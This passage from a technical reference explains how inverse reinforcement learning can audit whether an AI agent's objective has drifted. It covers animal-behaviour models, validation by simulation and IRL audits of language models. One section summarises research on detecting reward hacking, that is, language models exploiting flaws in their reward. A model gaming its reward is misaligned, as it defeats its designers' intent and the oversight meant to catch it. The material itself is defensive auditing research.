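Suppose A's share fell to 51% after a run of late deliveries, and A then became punctual again. The learning model, whose rewards are fixed, might predict a return to 67%, while a model whose rewards changed and were then frozen at their latest values would predict 51%. If 67 of the next 100 orders go to A, that result is about 190 times as probable under the learning model as under the changed-reward model. If 51 do, it is about 230 times as probable under the changed-reward model. These ratios assume independent orders, and would shrink to less than 2 if the agent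 chose one supplier for ten orders at a time. A model that keeps updating its rewards would also soon adjust to the agent's choices, so the most informative orders are those just after a surprising result.

Shifts favour learning if they follow relevant results, move in the direction those results justify, and get smaller as evidence accumulates in a stable market. A shift favours changed rewards if no relevant result came before it, or if it is towards a supplier that has just become worse by the original objective. A change in the balance between B and C while the agent is ordering only from A also favours changed rewards, provided that the suppliers have no features in common and exploration bonuses do not explain the change.

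A lasting change in behaviour is not evidence for either model. A learner with a fixed objective can abandon A permanently after a few bad deliveries, because it never sees A recover. Giving the agent a report on A would help distinguish the two models. An agent that responds to results may still have a new objective. For example, it may be learning about carbon emissions under a new objective, which the third model can cover if the auditor includes emissions among the features.

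The simulated learners in these studies follow textbook rules, and a language model agent may not. But if the model's parameters are fixed, anything it learns while working must come through its context or stored memory, so a complete log of both shows everything it could have learned from. The log should also record deletions, because an agent that loses its notes on A's late deliveries may return to A or start exploring again even though its objective hasn't changed.

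## Fitting a reward function that can change over time

If no learner with a fixed objective predicts the purchasing agent's orders well, the auditor can fit a model in which the reward function changes. Unrestricted changes in reward can fit any behaviour perfectly, so a useful model has to limit how the rewards may change. Researchers who study animals have developed two kinds of model. In smooth models, the importance of each goal changes gradually, while in switching models the agent jumps between a few fixed reward functions. Both can detect real changes in what an agent pursues, but they also tend to represent exploration as another objective. The figures for the purchasing agent in this section are original calculations.

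### Smooth change

Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, wanted to model animals whose goals change as they become tired, full or curious. In their method, dynamic IRL, the reward for being in situation s at time t is a weighted sum of K maps:

rₜ(s) = α₁(t) × u₁(s) + … + α_K(t) × u_K(s)

Each map u gives every place a fixed reward. A "water" map, for example, might have a high reward at a water port and almost none elsewhere. The weight α(t) sets how much the map counts at time t, and each weight follows a random walk:

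α(t) = α(t − 1) + ε, where ε is normal with mean 0 and variance σ²

A small σ makes the weights change slowly. These restrictions remove most of the unknowns. A separate reward for each of 127 places at each of 20 steps would require 2,540 numbers, while two maps and their weights require (127 + 20) × 2 = 294.

The agent then follows a Boltzmann policy based on long-term value:

Qₜ(s, a) = rₜ(s) + γ E[ln Σ exp Qₜ(s′, a′)]

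The sum runs over the actions a′ available in the next situation, s′. Because Qₜ appears on both sides of the equation, the agent plans as if its current rewards would last forever. This assumption is sensible for an agent that does not expect its objective to drift.

The fitting procedure alternates between two steps. It adjusts the maps with the weights fixed to make the recorded moves more probable, with a penalty on large map values. It then adjusts the weights with the maps fixed, with a penalty on sudden changes. Ashwood and colleagues chose the number of maps, σ and γ by testing how well each combination predicted held-out trajectories. In a simulated grid of 25 squares, an agent at first wanted water and later wanted to go home. From 160 trajectories of 50 steps each, the method accurately recovered both maps and their changing weights.

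All the trajectories share one set of weights, so the agent's priorities must change at about the same step in each. Ashwood and colleagues report that they need more than a hundred trajectories, because it may be impossible to tell from a single decision which goal is active. An auditor with only one long record would have to rely on the random walk to combine evidence from neighbouring orders. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) describes a way to track a changing utility function in real time, but the method requires the noisy gradients that a learner computes, which an order log does not contain.

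### Switching between reward functions

Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, assume instead that an agent has K fixed reward functions, which they call intentions, and follows one at a time. Their method is hierarchical inverse Q-learning (HIQL). The observer cannot see which intention is active. The intentions form a Markov chain, which means that the next one depends only on the current one:

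P(zₜ₊₁ = j | zₜ = i) = Λ(i, j)

Here zₜ is the intention at step t, and Λ is a table of switching probabilities. The fitting procedure is an example of expectation-maximisation:

1. Start with a guess at the reward functions and switching probabilities.
2. Calculate the probability that each intention was active at each step, given the whole record.
3. Refit each reward function, giving every step a weight equal to that probability, and update the switching probabilities.
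4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the fit stops improving.

Suppose the purchasing agent has two intentions. Under the first, it values A, B and C at 2, 1 and 0, and under the second, it is indifferent between them. If the two intentions are equally likely at the start, one order from C raises the probability of the second to 79%, because the agent orders from C 33% of the time under the second intention and 9% of the time under the first. Another order from C raises the probability to 93%, if the intention cannot have changed between the orders.

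The evidence for switching comes from runs like this. If the agent picked an intention afresh for every order, its record would be indistinguishable from that of an agent with a single set of intermediate preferences, however many orders we observed.

A Markov chain cannot represent a mouse that leaves a water port because it has just drunk there. Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025) address this in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*. Their method, SWIRL, lets the probability of switching between reward functions depend on the animal's location, and lets the reward depend on where the animal has just been. In a simulated grid where water gave a reward only once per visit, only the version with both additions recovered the reward functions accurately. However, longer memory requires much more computation, because 127 places give 16,129 pairs of current and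 previous place, and each additional place remembered multiplies that number by 127.

Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, avoid this growth with a recurrent neural network, which condenses the history so far into a fixed set of numbers. In their method, PRISM, the network gives each intention k a weight f_k. The probability that the intention was active is then

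P(zₜ = k | record) = f_k × π_k(aₜ | sₜ) / Σⱼ [fⱼ × πⱼ(aₜ | sₜ)]

where π_k is the Boltzmann policy for intention k.

To test PRISM, Sheng and colleagues simulated an agent that becomes frustrated. Each barrier it meets on the way to its goal adds 15 percentage points to the probability that it will give up and go back, up to 90%. The table shows how far the value of each recovered policy was from that of the true policy, so lower figures are better.

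| Method | Error for "reach the goal" | Error for "give up" |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 2.40 | 5.60 |
| HIQL | 2.51 | 6.12 |
| A single reward function | 2.06 | 6.74 |

Sheng and colleagues write that PRISM had the lowest error for both intentions, but the single reward function had a slightly lower error for the goal-reaching intention, by about as much as PRISM's own results varied. In a similar grid, Zhu and colleagues found that a single fitted reward function was a mixture that leaned towards the goal. Modelling the switches therefore helped mainly with the intention a single reward function would have missed.

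### Mice in a labyrinth

Researchers have applied all four methods to the same recordings of mice exploring a dark labyrinth of 127 nodes for seven hours. Ten of the mice were thirsty and could drink from a port at one end of the labyrinth, at most once every 90 seconds. Another ten had not been deprived of water and had no port. At each node, a mouse could stay, turn left, turn right or go back.

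Ashwood and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to select 200 similar trajectories from the thirsty mice and 207 from the others. This also removed roughly the first 25 trajectories of each animal, when it had the most to learn. For the thirsty mice, they found a "water" map and a "home" map. The reward for home overtook the reward for water after about six seconds in the labyrinth. For the other mice, they found a "home" map and one they called "explore". In both groups, dynamic IRL predicted held-out trajectories much better than two methods with a fixed reward function.

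Zhu and colleagues found two intentions in each cohort, which they called "thirsty" and "tired" for the thirsty mice, and "exploring" and "tired" for the others. A mouse that was exploring was more likely to switch to "tired" at the next step than to keep exploring. Ke and colleagues cut the thirsty mice's recordings into 238 trajectories of 500 steps, without selecting similar ones, and found a third intention, "explore". Sheng and colleagues used the same 238 trajectories and found the same three intentions.

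| Method | How rewards change | Data from the thirsty mice | Goals found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic IRL | Gradual changes in weights | 200 short trajectories | Water, home |
| HIQL | Markov chain | 200 short trajectories | Water, home |
| SWIRL | Switches that depend on location | 238 trajectories of 500 steps | Water, home, explore |
| PRISM | Recurrent network | 238 trajectories of 500 steps | Water, home, explore |

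So whether thirsty mice appeared to have an exploratory goal correlated with how the researchers had prepared the data. An auditor who keeps only typical sessions could remove the exploration, and perhaps the drift, before fitting a reward function.

PRISM's average log-likelihood on held-out moves was −0.65, compared with −0.73 for SWIRL and −0.87 for a single reward function. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the moves the mice made was 52% for PRISM, 48% for SWIRL and 42% for the single reward function. Guessing among four moves would give 25%.

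This comparison may overstate PRISM's advantage. At each step, its network receives the mouse's current move as well as its location, and then weights the intentions that explain that move. If the reported score uses those weights, it doesn't measure how well PRISM predicts moves in advance. Suppose an agent orders from three suppliers at random, and the model has three intentions, each of which picks a different supplier 95% of the time. A network that receives the order as input can select the matching intention and score ln 0.95 = −0.05, although no forecast made before the order could average better than ln(1/3) = −1.10. Sheng and colleagues also compared PRISM only with the version of SWIRL that uses one previous location, whereas Ke and colleagues report that versions using longer histories predicted the mice better.

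PRISM's score also kept rising as the researchers added intentions, from −0.65 with three to −0.52 with six. They chose three because the gains became smaller and three were easy to interpret. An auditor should therefore not assume that the number of intentions in such a model is the number the agent has.

### Gradual or sudden changes

Zhu and colleagues argue that animals switch goals suddenly, because HIQL predicted the labyrinth data better than dynamic IRL did in both cohorts. But in their simulated grid, HIQL also did better when each method had only one reward function and so could not represent any change. At least part of its advantage therefore came from solving the ordinary IRL problem better.

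The grid results were also more mixed than their summary suggests. With a suitable σ, dynamic IRL had an error of 2.97 for the goal-reaching policy, compared with 5.58 for HIQL, even though the simulated agent was designed to switch suddenly, which should favour HIQL. Dynamic IRL performed poorly on the other policy, however, and its estimate of when the agent gave up was wrong.

Sudden changes can also look gradual in an average. If 100 copies of the purchasing agent each changed objective overnight, but on different days spread over several months, their average choices would shift slowly. Dynamic IRL would fit one set of smoothly changing weights to all the copies, and those weights would describe none of them. An auditor who wants to date a change has to look at individual runs.

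Most of the changes in these studies are temporary, so they would not count as drift. A thirsty mouse goes to the water and then home, and does the same on its next visit. Sheng and colleagues also applied PRISM to videos of people remotely operating a robot arm, and interpreted its four intentions as approaching or leaving an object, grasping it, carrying it and idling. A person moving a cup goes through all these phases with the same objective. To look for drift, an auditor could fit the intentions to a baseline period, then check whether the agent later divides its time among them differently or whether a new intention is needed to explain its behaviour.

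### How exploration becomes an objective

Dynamic IRL has no separate parameter for choice precision. Ashwood and colleagues explain that the size of the weights takes its place, since larger weights make choices more deterministic. Any change in randomness therefore appears as a change in the reward function.

Suppose an auditor gives the purchasing agent one map for orders from A and another for orders from B, with C fixed at 0. The original weights are 2 and 1. If the agent's precision halves, the weights fall to 1 and 0.5, and the agent would seem to be losing interest in both suppliers. If its objective changes as in the earlier example, they move to 1.73 and 1.5. An auditor could still tell the cases apart by the ratio of the weights, as with scale and direction before. But the random walk penalises the squared size of each change, which is 1² + 0.5² = 1.25 for the halved precision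 and 0.27² + 0.5² = 0.32 for the changed objective. The penalty is therefore almost four times as large for a harmless increase in randomness as for real drift.

In a switching model, randomness in an agent's choices can show up as an extra intention. If the agent picks at random on some orders, the model can fit a second intention with a flat reward function, which gives every supplier the same reward. If the agent pursues one objective throughout but less precisely on some days than on others, the model can fit two intentions, one with a scaled-down copy of the other's reward function. An auditor should check for flat and scaled-down reward functions before counting objectives.

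The "explore" rewards from the labyrinth are hard to interpret for similar reasons. In Ashwood and colleagues' map, many places are rewarding, home is very unrewarding, and one of the most rewarding places is close to home. A curious mouse might have these rewards, but so might one that only wanted to get out of its cage. The map never changes, so at a given weight the hundredth visit to a dead end is as rewarding as the first. If the mouse were exploring to learn, familiar places should become less rewarding.

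In the "explore" mode of the SWIRL algorithm, a mouse's reward on a scale from 0 to 1 is 0.7 for reaching the water port from elsewhere, 0.4 for staying there and 1.0 for leaving, so some interest in water remains. Wang, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling*, used SWIRL to divide the trajectories and counted any part not directed at the water or the exit as exploration. Their reward map for exploration was nearly uniform but lower near the water port, which they take as a sign that the mice had temporarily lost interest in water.

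A category for leftover behaviour is risky for an auditor because it can contain random movement, attempts to learn, and the pursuit of any objective for which the model has no map. If the purchasing agent began to favour suppliers with low carbon emissions, and the model had maps only for price and punctuality, it could label some of the drift as "explore".

There is some evidence that a switching model can separate kinds of exploration. Zhu and colleagues applied HIQL to nine thirsty mice that chose between two water spouts, only one of which worked at a time. The working spout changed once a mouse had performed well for long enough. The researchers settled on three intentions:

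- "Exploitation": the mouse stayed with a spout that had just paid and left one that had not. It was right 86% of the time.
- "Disengaged": it usually stayed after a success but chose at random after an error.
- "Exploration": it switched spouts whatever had just happened. This usually lasted only a few trials, mostly just after the working spout had changed.

Choosing at random and switching deliberately resemble random and directed exploration, respectively. But switching after a success taught the mouse little in this task, because trying the same spout again would have revealed just as well whether the working spout had changed. Calling the behaviour "exploration" therefore goes beyond what the choices show. The statistical criterion also supported two intentions about as well as three, and the researchers chose three partly because they were easier to interpret biologically.

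Ke and colleagues fitted five modes to the behaviour of mice wandering around an empty arena, then compared the rewards inferred for each mode with changes in dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward. The correlation was 0.48 in a mode that favoured sniffing, which they interpret as exploratory, and between 0.04 and 0.40 in the other four. This modestly supports the idea that mice find exploring rewarding in itself. An auditor checking whether a purchasing agent's assigned objective has changed has no comparable signal from outside the agent's behaviour.

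### A model that separates exploration from drift

To separate the two, a model needs different parameters for randomness, information-seeking and the objective. The following combination is a proposal original to this reference. For an agent whose choices do not affect later situations, Pₜ(a), the probability of option a at time t, follows the Boltzmann formula with a precision βₜ that may vary over time and the value

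Vₜ(a) = dₜ · mₜ(a) + cₜ × nₜ(a)

The terms are:

- dₜ, the objective: a list of weights on features such as price and punctuality. Its length is always 1, so only its direction can change.
- mₜ(a), the features that the agent expects option a to have, given the results it has seen so far.
- nₜ(a), the agent's uncertainty about option a, for example 1/√N after N orders.
- cₜ, the strength of the information bonus.

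The auditor fits the model by maximising

Σ ln Pₜ(aₜ) − λ × (number of changes in d) − Σ (ln βₜ − ln βₜ₋₁)² / (2σ²) − Σ (cₜ − cₜ₋₁)² / (2τ²)

The first sum rewards a good fit. λ sets a large penalty for each change of objective, while the last two sums let precision and the information bonus drift with only a small penalty, at rates set by σ and τ. The fitted model therefore includes a new objective only when it explains the record much better than changes in randomness and curiosity do.

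The table shows what would happen with exact choice probabilities and a separate value for each supplier. We first shift the three values so that their average is zero, because adding a constant to all of them changes nothing. Precision is relative to the original agent's, and an angle measures how far the fitted objective has turned.

| Cause of the change | Fitted precision | Turn in the objective |
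|---|---|---|
| Halved precision | 50% | 0° |
| Changed objective | 94% | 23° |
| Random picks on 48% of orders | 45% | 9° |
| Earlier exploration bonuses, in a model without nₜ | 71% | 119° |
| The same bonuses, in a model with the right nₜ | 100% | 0° |

The bonuses are from the agent that had tried C only once. Without a term for uncertainty, a single moment of directed exploration would look like a much larger change of objective than the real one. Random choices also shift the fitted objective slightly, as they did the ratio of log-odds. An auditor who suspects random choices could add a fixed probability of them to the model.

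λ sets how much evidence is needed for the model to report a new objective. With 200 typical orders from each period, before and after the objective changed, allowing d to change raises the log-likelihood by about 4.6, half the preference statistic of 9.2. With λ at 5, the model would attribute the change to lower precision. With 400 orders from each period, the gain would be about 9.2 and the model would report a new objective. If precision had halved instead, the gain would be close to zero however many orders there were. The auditor could set λ from baseline runs so that the model rarely reports a change when there was none.

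Adding suppliers would not by itself make the parameters identifiable. The shares of n suppliers provide n − 1 independent numbers in each period. If every supplier has its own value, estimating the direction of the objective takes n − 2 of these and estimating the precision takes the last, so none are left to estimate the information bonus. The auditor therefore needs prices, delivery times and uncertainty to vary within each period, or has to vary them in an experiment. The model of changing beliefs must also be roughly right, because any error in mₜ can be mistaken for a change in d.

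### The preference for few switches

The penalty on changes of objective is based on Shehab and colleagues' search for the fewest reward switches. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step, extending each interval until no fixed reward function can explain all the choices in it, then starts a new interval. They prove that this gives the smallest possible number of switches and that the computing time grows polynomially with the size of the problem.

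For recorded choices, the algorithm allows each estimated probability a margin of error. In their experiments, the margin for a probability estimated from n choices was

√[ln(20,000) / (2n)]

With 200 choices, this is about 16 percentage points, as large as the fall in A's share. To detect the purchasing agent's changed objective, the algorithm would need roughly 1,300 copies of the agent at every step, which explains why it missed switches when data were scarce. It also has no separate precision term, so with enough data it would report a switch if only the agent's precision halved.

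The algorithm makes the unusual assumption that the agent plans as if it knew in advance when its objective would change, because its value at each step includes the rewards it will have later. Such an agent might prepare for the change, for example by moving towards a place that it does not want to visit yet. Dynamic IRL assumes no foresight. The difference does not matter for independent orders, but if the proposed model used long-term values, an auditor would have to choose between the two assumptions. Assuming no foresight seems more natural for unintended drift.

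Favouring few switches works poorly when drift is gradual, because the model has to represent a slow turn as a series of steps or miss it. Shehab and colleagues instead look for the smallest number of maps and let their weights vary freely. They tested this method on a simulated agent whose weights followed a random walk, and used the recovered rewards to predict behaviour in two altered grids. The method's average log-likelihoods were −1.252 and −1.244, close to the −1.250 and −1.222 of the true rewards. Dynamic IRL scored −1.355 and −1.278, although the agent's weights changed in exactly the way it assumes. However, dynamic IRL received far fewer trajectories, because it was too slow to process as many.

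Researchers have tested several parts of the proposed model separately. The Swait–Louviere test separates precision from preferences when the date of the change is known. Luo and colleagues' model of the slot machine task separates an information bonus from noise in people whose objective stays the same. Shehab and colleagues tested the preference for few switches in simulations, and Ashwood and colleagues tested gradually changing weights using data from mice. None of these studies fitted all the parts together, and none fitted a changing reward function to a language model agent.

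### When people's preferences change

A similar-sounding method deals with a different problem. Developers often train language models on pairs of responses, using labels that record which response a person preferred. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, point out that these preferences can change, so old labels may teach a model what people used to want. Their method, non-stationary direct preference optimisation, assumes that the probability of preferring response y to response y′ at time t is

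P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp[−(rₜ(y) − rₜ(y′))])

where the reward function rₜ represents people's preferences at that time. To favour recent labels, *Right Now, Wrong Then* multiplies the influence of each by γ^(age), where γ is a number below 1. With γ at 0.95, a label that is 20 steps old counts for 36% as much as a new one. When Son and colleagues introduced changes into preference data, models trained in this way significantly outperformed those trained by methods that ignore the date of a label, and they did no worse when preferences stayed the same.

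The changing reward function here represents the preferences of the people who supply the labels. The method helps a model keep up with those preferences, but does not test whether an agent has departed from its objective. It would be poorly suited to that test because it gradually discards the old data that an auditor would compare with the new. But an auditor should find out whether the operator has retrained the agent on newer preferences. If the operator now cares more about punctuality than price, a correctly updated purchasing agent will show a lasting change of objective, which will look the same in the fitted model as unwanted drift.

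## Checking a fitted model before trusting its verdict

A model with a changing reward function can predict the purchasing agent's orders better than a model with a fixed one even if the agent's objective never changed. Before concluding that the objective has drifted, an auditor needs to know how often the method produces a false positive. The most direct way to find out is to test the method on simulated agents whose objectives the auditor has chosen. The figures for the purchasing agent and the base rates in this section are original calculations.

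### Why better prediction is not enough

Suppose the agent always values suppliers A, B and C at 2, 1 and 0, but its choice precision alternates between 1 in odd weeks and 0.5 in even weeks. The auditor fits one model with a single reward function and another with separate reward functions for odd and even weeks. Both assume constant precision. Over 1,000 new orders, the second model's log-likelihood would typically be about 16 higher, so the orders are several million times as probable under it as under the first.

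The second model captures a real pattern, but it represents a change in randomness as a change in reward. This is not overfitting, because neither model was fitted to the new orders. A third model with one reward function and two precisions would predict equally well with fewer parameters. The auditor should therefore compare a model of drift with the best available model of exploration, because beating a model in which nothing changes shows only that behaviour varied.

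A better fit does not establish how many objectives an agent has either. As with the mice, PRISM's held-out log-likelihood on the robot-arm videos rose with every added intention, from −2.52 with one to −0.82 with six. Sheng and colleagues warn that too many intentions split the recorded behaviour into fragments that nobody can name.

### Four simulated agents

To measure how often a method is wrong, the auditor can proceed as follows:

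1. Estimate the agent's reward function and precision from a baseline period.
2. Simulate records as long as the real one in which, halfway through, neither the objective nor exploration changes, only exploration changes, only the objective changes, or both change.
3. Fit the model to each simulated record exactly as to the real one, and count how often it reports drift.
4. Repeat the exercise with a kind of exploration that the model does not assume.

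With 1,000 simulated records for each case, the standard error of a 5% false alarm rate would be about 0.7 percentage points.

A model with many parameters needs simulations, but for the earlier test based on log-odds, a normal approximation gives the expected results. The percentages in the table show how often that test would report drift with 200 or 5,000 orders in each period. Drift here means the changed objective from the earlier examples, with values of 1.73, 1.5 and 0. Exploration halves the agent's precision when the noise model is right, as the test assumes, but when the noise model is wrong, the agent explores by picking a supplier at random on 48% of orders.

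| What changed | Verdict of drift | Right noise model, 200 orders | Right noise model, 5,000 orders | Wrong noise model, 200 orders | Wrong noise model, 5,000 orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | False | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Exploration only | False | 5% | 5% | 10% | 89% |
| Drift only | Correct | 82% | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| Both | Correct | 48% | 100% | 28% | 100% |

With 200 orders, the test detects drift much less often if the agent has also begun to explore, because random choices shrink the difference that the test measures. An auditor who simulated only an agent that drifts without exploring would overestimate the test's power.

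More data fixes this problem but makes the wrong noise model more harmful, because with 5,000 orders the test can detect the slight shift that random picks cause in the ratio of log-odds. An auditor who validated the test only with halved precision would see a reassuring 5% in both columns.

Directed exploration causes similar errors. If an information bonus raised the value of C by 0.5 throughout the later period, the test would indicate drift in about 18% of records with 200 orders. The auditor should therefore simulate several kinds of exploration. If the model also estimates precision or an information bonus, the auditor should tabulate its verdicts on exploration too, because a verdict of drift alone is only partly correct when both the objective and exploration have changed.

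Experiments with language models can help an auditor choose which agents to simulate. According to *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, the noise in the choices of GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash did not fade over time, while o3-mini settled too early on whichever option was leading. The simulated agents should therefore include some whose randomness stays constant and some whose randomness fades. Changing the sampling temperature did not systematically shift the models' exploration strategies. To make some real copies of an agent explore more when testing the method, an auditor may therefore have to change how much those copies know about the suppliers or how many orders remain. Changing the goal in a copy's instructions would create drift.

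A brief search found no published study that simulates changes in both reward and randomness and tests whether a method can tell them apart. The closest experiments change only the reward. Shehab and colleagues tested an algorithm in simulations with ten reward functions, and it never reported more switches than had occurred. This is encouraging, but a simulated agent whose randomness also changed would have been a harder test. Sheng and colleagues tested PRISM on a simulated agent that always switched between two goals, so their experiment cannot show how often PRISM would split a single goal in two.

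### How errors about the agent distort its inferred reward

Every IRL method assumes a rule that connects rewards to behaviour, and no such rule fits a real agent exactly. Skalse and Abate work out which errors matter when the observer has unlimited data. An observer who assumes a Boltzmann policy will still infer a reward function with the right optimal policies if the agent takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often, whatever its reasons for taking the others.

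This guarantee covers only the best actions. An epsilon-greedy purchasing agent that prefers A to B and B to C orders from B and C equally often, so a Boltzmann model would correctly infer that A is best but wrongly value B and C equally. If the agent's objective changed so that C overtook B, its orders would stay the same, and no method could detect the change from them. The observer is guaranteed the right ranking of all policies only if the agent follows a Boltzmann policy, although the observer may be wrong about its precision.

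Even the weaker guarantee does not cover some agents, such as the earlier Thompson sampler that chose the best supplier least often. An observer who wrongly assumes that the agent always acts optimally has no guarantee.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, a follow-up by the same researchers, measures the size of the errors. It first removes differences between two reward functions that cannot affect how they rank policies. The distance between the functions is then 0 if they rank all policies the same way and 1 if they are exact opposites. The paper proves that two reward functions can have a distance close to 1 and still produce almost identical Boltzmann policies.

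A nearly indifferent purchasing agent shows how this can happen. If it values A at 0.01 and the other suppliers at 0, it sends 33.6% of its orders to A. If it values A at −0.01, it sends 33.1%. The two objectives are opposites, but the shares differ by only half a percentage point, so a tiny error in measuring the shares could reverse the inferred objective. An auditor can guard against this with the earlier check for a significant preference in each period.

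Errors in the discount factor are harder to guard against. The follow-up to Skalse and Abate's earlier work proves that, however small the error, the reward function an observer infers can be about 0.5 or more away from the true one. Skalse and Abate had at first expected a nearly correct discount factor to lead to a nearly correct reward function.

The earlier delivery robot example helps explain this result. Adding v to the reward on leaving a place and subtracting 0.9 × v on arriving left the robot's behaviour unchanged. If the true discount factor is 0.91 instead of 0.9, these changes no longer cancel, and each arrival at the shop gains an extra 0.01 × v. This is 0.1 when v is 10, but 10 when v is 1,000. We can't bound v by observing behaviour, so a small error in the discount factor can have a large effect. The same paper proves a similar result for errors about how actions change the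 situation.

The purchasing agent avoids both problems because its orders do not affect its later situation. For other agents, an auditor can reduce the risk by restricting the set of reward functions, for example to those that depend on a few named features. This rules out extreme values of v but helps only if the true reward function is in the set.

These theorems describe the worst case. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated how ordinary observers fare when people plan badly. The simulated people overestimated their control over events, were too optimistic, ignored the distant future or had other biases. In 20 random environments, each with 64 possible reward functions, an observer tried to identify the true function from up to 30 actions. An observer that treated the biased people as Boltzmann agents could do worse than one that ignored their behaviour and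 kept its initial beliefs.

In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby and never considers a larger one further away. An observer who assumes Boltzmann-rational choices concludes that the small reward must be worth nearly as much as the large one. An operator who shortens an agent's planning horizon, perhaps to save money, could therefore make its objective appear to change.

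An approximate model of the bias was often good enough. Observers who assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength usually did much better than those who assumed Boltzmann choice. So did observers who knew that a person was short-sighted but used the wrong formula to model it. An auditor should therefore put more effort into finding out what kind of mistakes an agent makes than into measuring them precisely.

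Biased agents can reveal more about their objectives than good planners. In a driving simulation, drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way whichever of four reward functions they had. An observer who modelled them correctly still typically gave the true function a probability of only 25%, the same as a guess. For drivers who planned three steps ahead, the probability was about 50%. A finding of "no drift" is therefore weak evidence if the agent would have behaved the same way under the original objective and a changed one.

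### What IRL has recovered from language models

Researchers have begun to use IRL to audit language models, usually by training a model with a known reward and checking whether they can recover it. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, trained models to write less toxic text, with a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then gave each trained model and its original version the same prompts, and assumed that the trained model's objective favoured its own response, y, over the original model's response, y′:

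P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp[−α θ · (φ(y) − φ(y′))])

Here φ turns a response into a list of numbers that represent its content, θ is the list of weights in the reward function, and α is a fixed precision. Many different sets of weights could explain the same responses, so the method estimates a probability distribution over the weights. It does this in five rounds, each starting from the distribution estimated in the previous one.

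The recovered reward identified the trained model's response in about 75% of pairs for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 77% for an 8-billion-parameter one. On a second task, which rewarded helpfulness, both figures were about 73%. The researchers also used the recovered reward to train the original 1-billion-parameter model. A reward recovered after two or more rounds of inference reduced toxicity about as well as the true reward did. With a reward from only one round, the model learned to avoid toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And".

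The uncertainty of the inferred reward can be useful in itself. When the researchers added irrelevant keywords to some prompts, this uncertainty distinguished the affected responses with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.88, while the toxicity classifier alone scored below 0.6. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen affected response scores higher than an unaffected one, so 0.5 is chance.

Bou and colleagues treat the narrowing of the distribution from round to round as evidence that the method is resolving the ambiguity, and suggest that a widening would reveal conflicting data. But the equations they optimise imply that the distribution cannot widen. For each weight, a fully optimised round gives

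1 / (new variance) = 1 / (old variance) + α² Σ E[p(1 − p)] × (Δφ)²

where p is the predicted probability that the trained model's response is preferred, E is the average over the new distribution, and Δφ is the difference between the two responses in the relevant feature. The last term is never negative, so the variance cannot rise, whatever the responses are. This derivation is original to this reference.

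Combining data from different rounds can seriously mislead a drift audit. Suppose the first round's data alone give an estimate of 1 for a weight, and the second round's data alone give −1, each with a standard error of 0.1. With normal errors, the combined estimate is 0, with a standard error of 0.07. The auditor would be more confident than after the first round, but in a value that neither round supports.

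Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, look for reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in a reward to score highly without doing what its designers wanted. They also compare a trained model with its original version, and assume that

π_trained(y | x) ∝ π_original(y | x) × exp[R(x, y) / β]

where x is the prompt, y is the response, R is the reward, and β controls how strongly training kept the model close to the original. They train a neural network to pick out the trained model's response from a set that also contains four responses by the original. The score that the network learns to give each response is the inferred reward.

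The researchers tested the method on five known reward models. The rank correlation between the inferred and true rewards was 0.81 to 0.89, although the paper's introduction says it was at least 0.89 in every case. The two rewards ranked pairs of responses the same way 84% to 88% of the time. When the researchers trained new models on the inferred rewards, GPT-4 preferred the new models' responses to the original models' 46% to 49% of the time, so the new and original models were hard to tell apart.

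One paper's method for finding reward hacking splits the inferred reward into many features and looks for those that are unusually active in known examples of hacking. Scores based on these features distinguished hacked from ordinary responses with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.91, compared with 0.58 to 0.79 for simpler methods. Precision is above 90% according to the paper's summary, but its tables include no precision at a chosen threshold. The method needs about 100 to 500 examples of hacking, so it is less useful against new kinds.

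*IR3* comes closer to detecting drift, because an auditor could use it to compare last month's agent with this month's. But it would interpret a change in randomness as a change in reward. If the purchasing agent's precision halved, the log ratios of new to old shares would be −0.27 for A, 0.23 for B and 0.73 for C. The method would then infer that the agent had been rewarded for choosing C over B and B over A, the reverse of its actual preferences.

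Neither method lets the reward change over time. *The Alignment Auditor* fits one set of weights to all its data, and its rounds are parts of a single dataset with no time order. *IR3* infers one fixed reward from two versions of a model. To adapt *The Alignment Auditor*, an auditor could divide the data by date and widen the distribution before each new round:

new starting variance = old variance + τ²

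The constant τ sets how far the weights may move between rounds, so that older evidence counts for less. The auditor would also have to estimate α separately for each round and fix the length of θ, as in the previous section's model. The feature map φ must also stay the same, or an update to the text encoder could look like drift.

To adapt *IR3*, the auditor could compare a series of dated versions and include copies of the original agent at different precisions. If one of those copies explained the later responses as well as a new reward did, the auditor would have no reason to report drift. Both methods also treat each response as an isolated choice. If the agent learns from the results of earlier actions, the auditor would also need to model its changing beliefs.

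A related method, from *Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025), focuses on pairs that the inferred reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. The paper reports better results than earlier IRL methods on a toxicity task. In a drift audit, these pairs might contain the first signs of a new objective. They would also contain many of the agent's random choices, so before relying on the method, the auditor should run it on the simulated agent that only explores.

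### How often a positive verdict is right

When drift is rare, even a well-validated method can be wrong most of the times it reports drift. Suppose drift occurs in 1% of 10,000 audited periods, and the method detects 90% of real drift but raises a false alarm in 5% of the other periods. It would report drift correctly in 90 periods and wrongly in 495, so only about 15% of its 585 reports would be correct.

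The result depends heavily on which periods the auditor examines. If a CUSUM alarm has already screened out most periods without drift, so that 10% of the remaining periods contain drift, the same method would be right 67% of the time.

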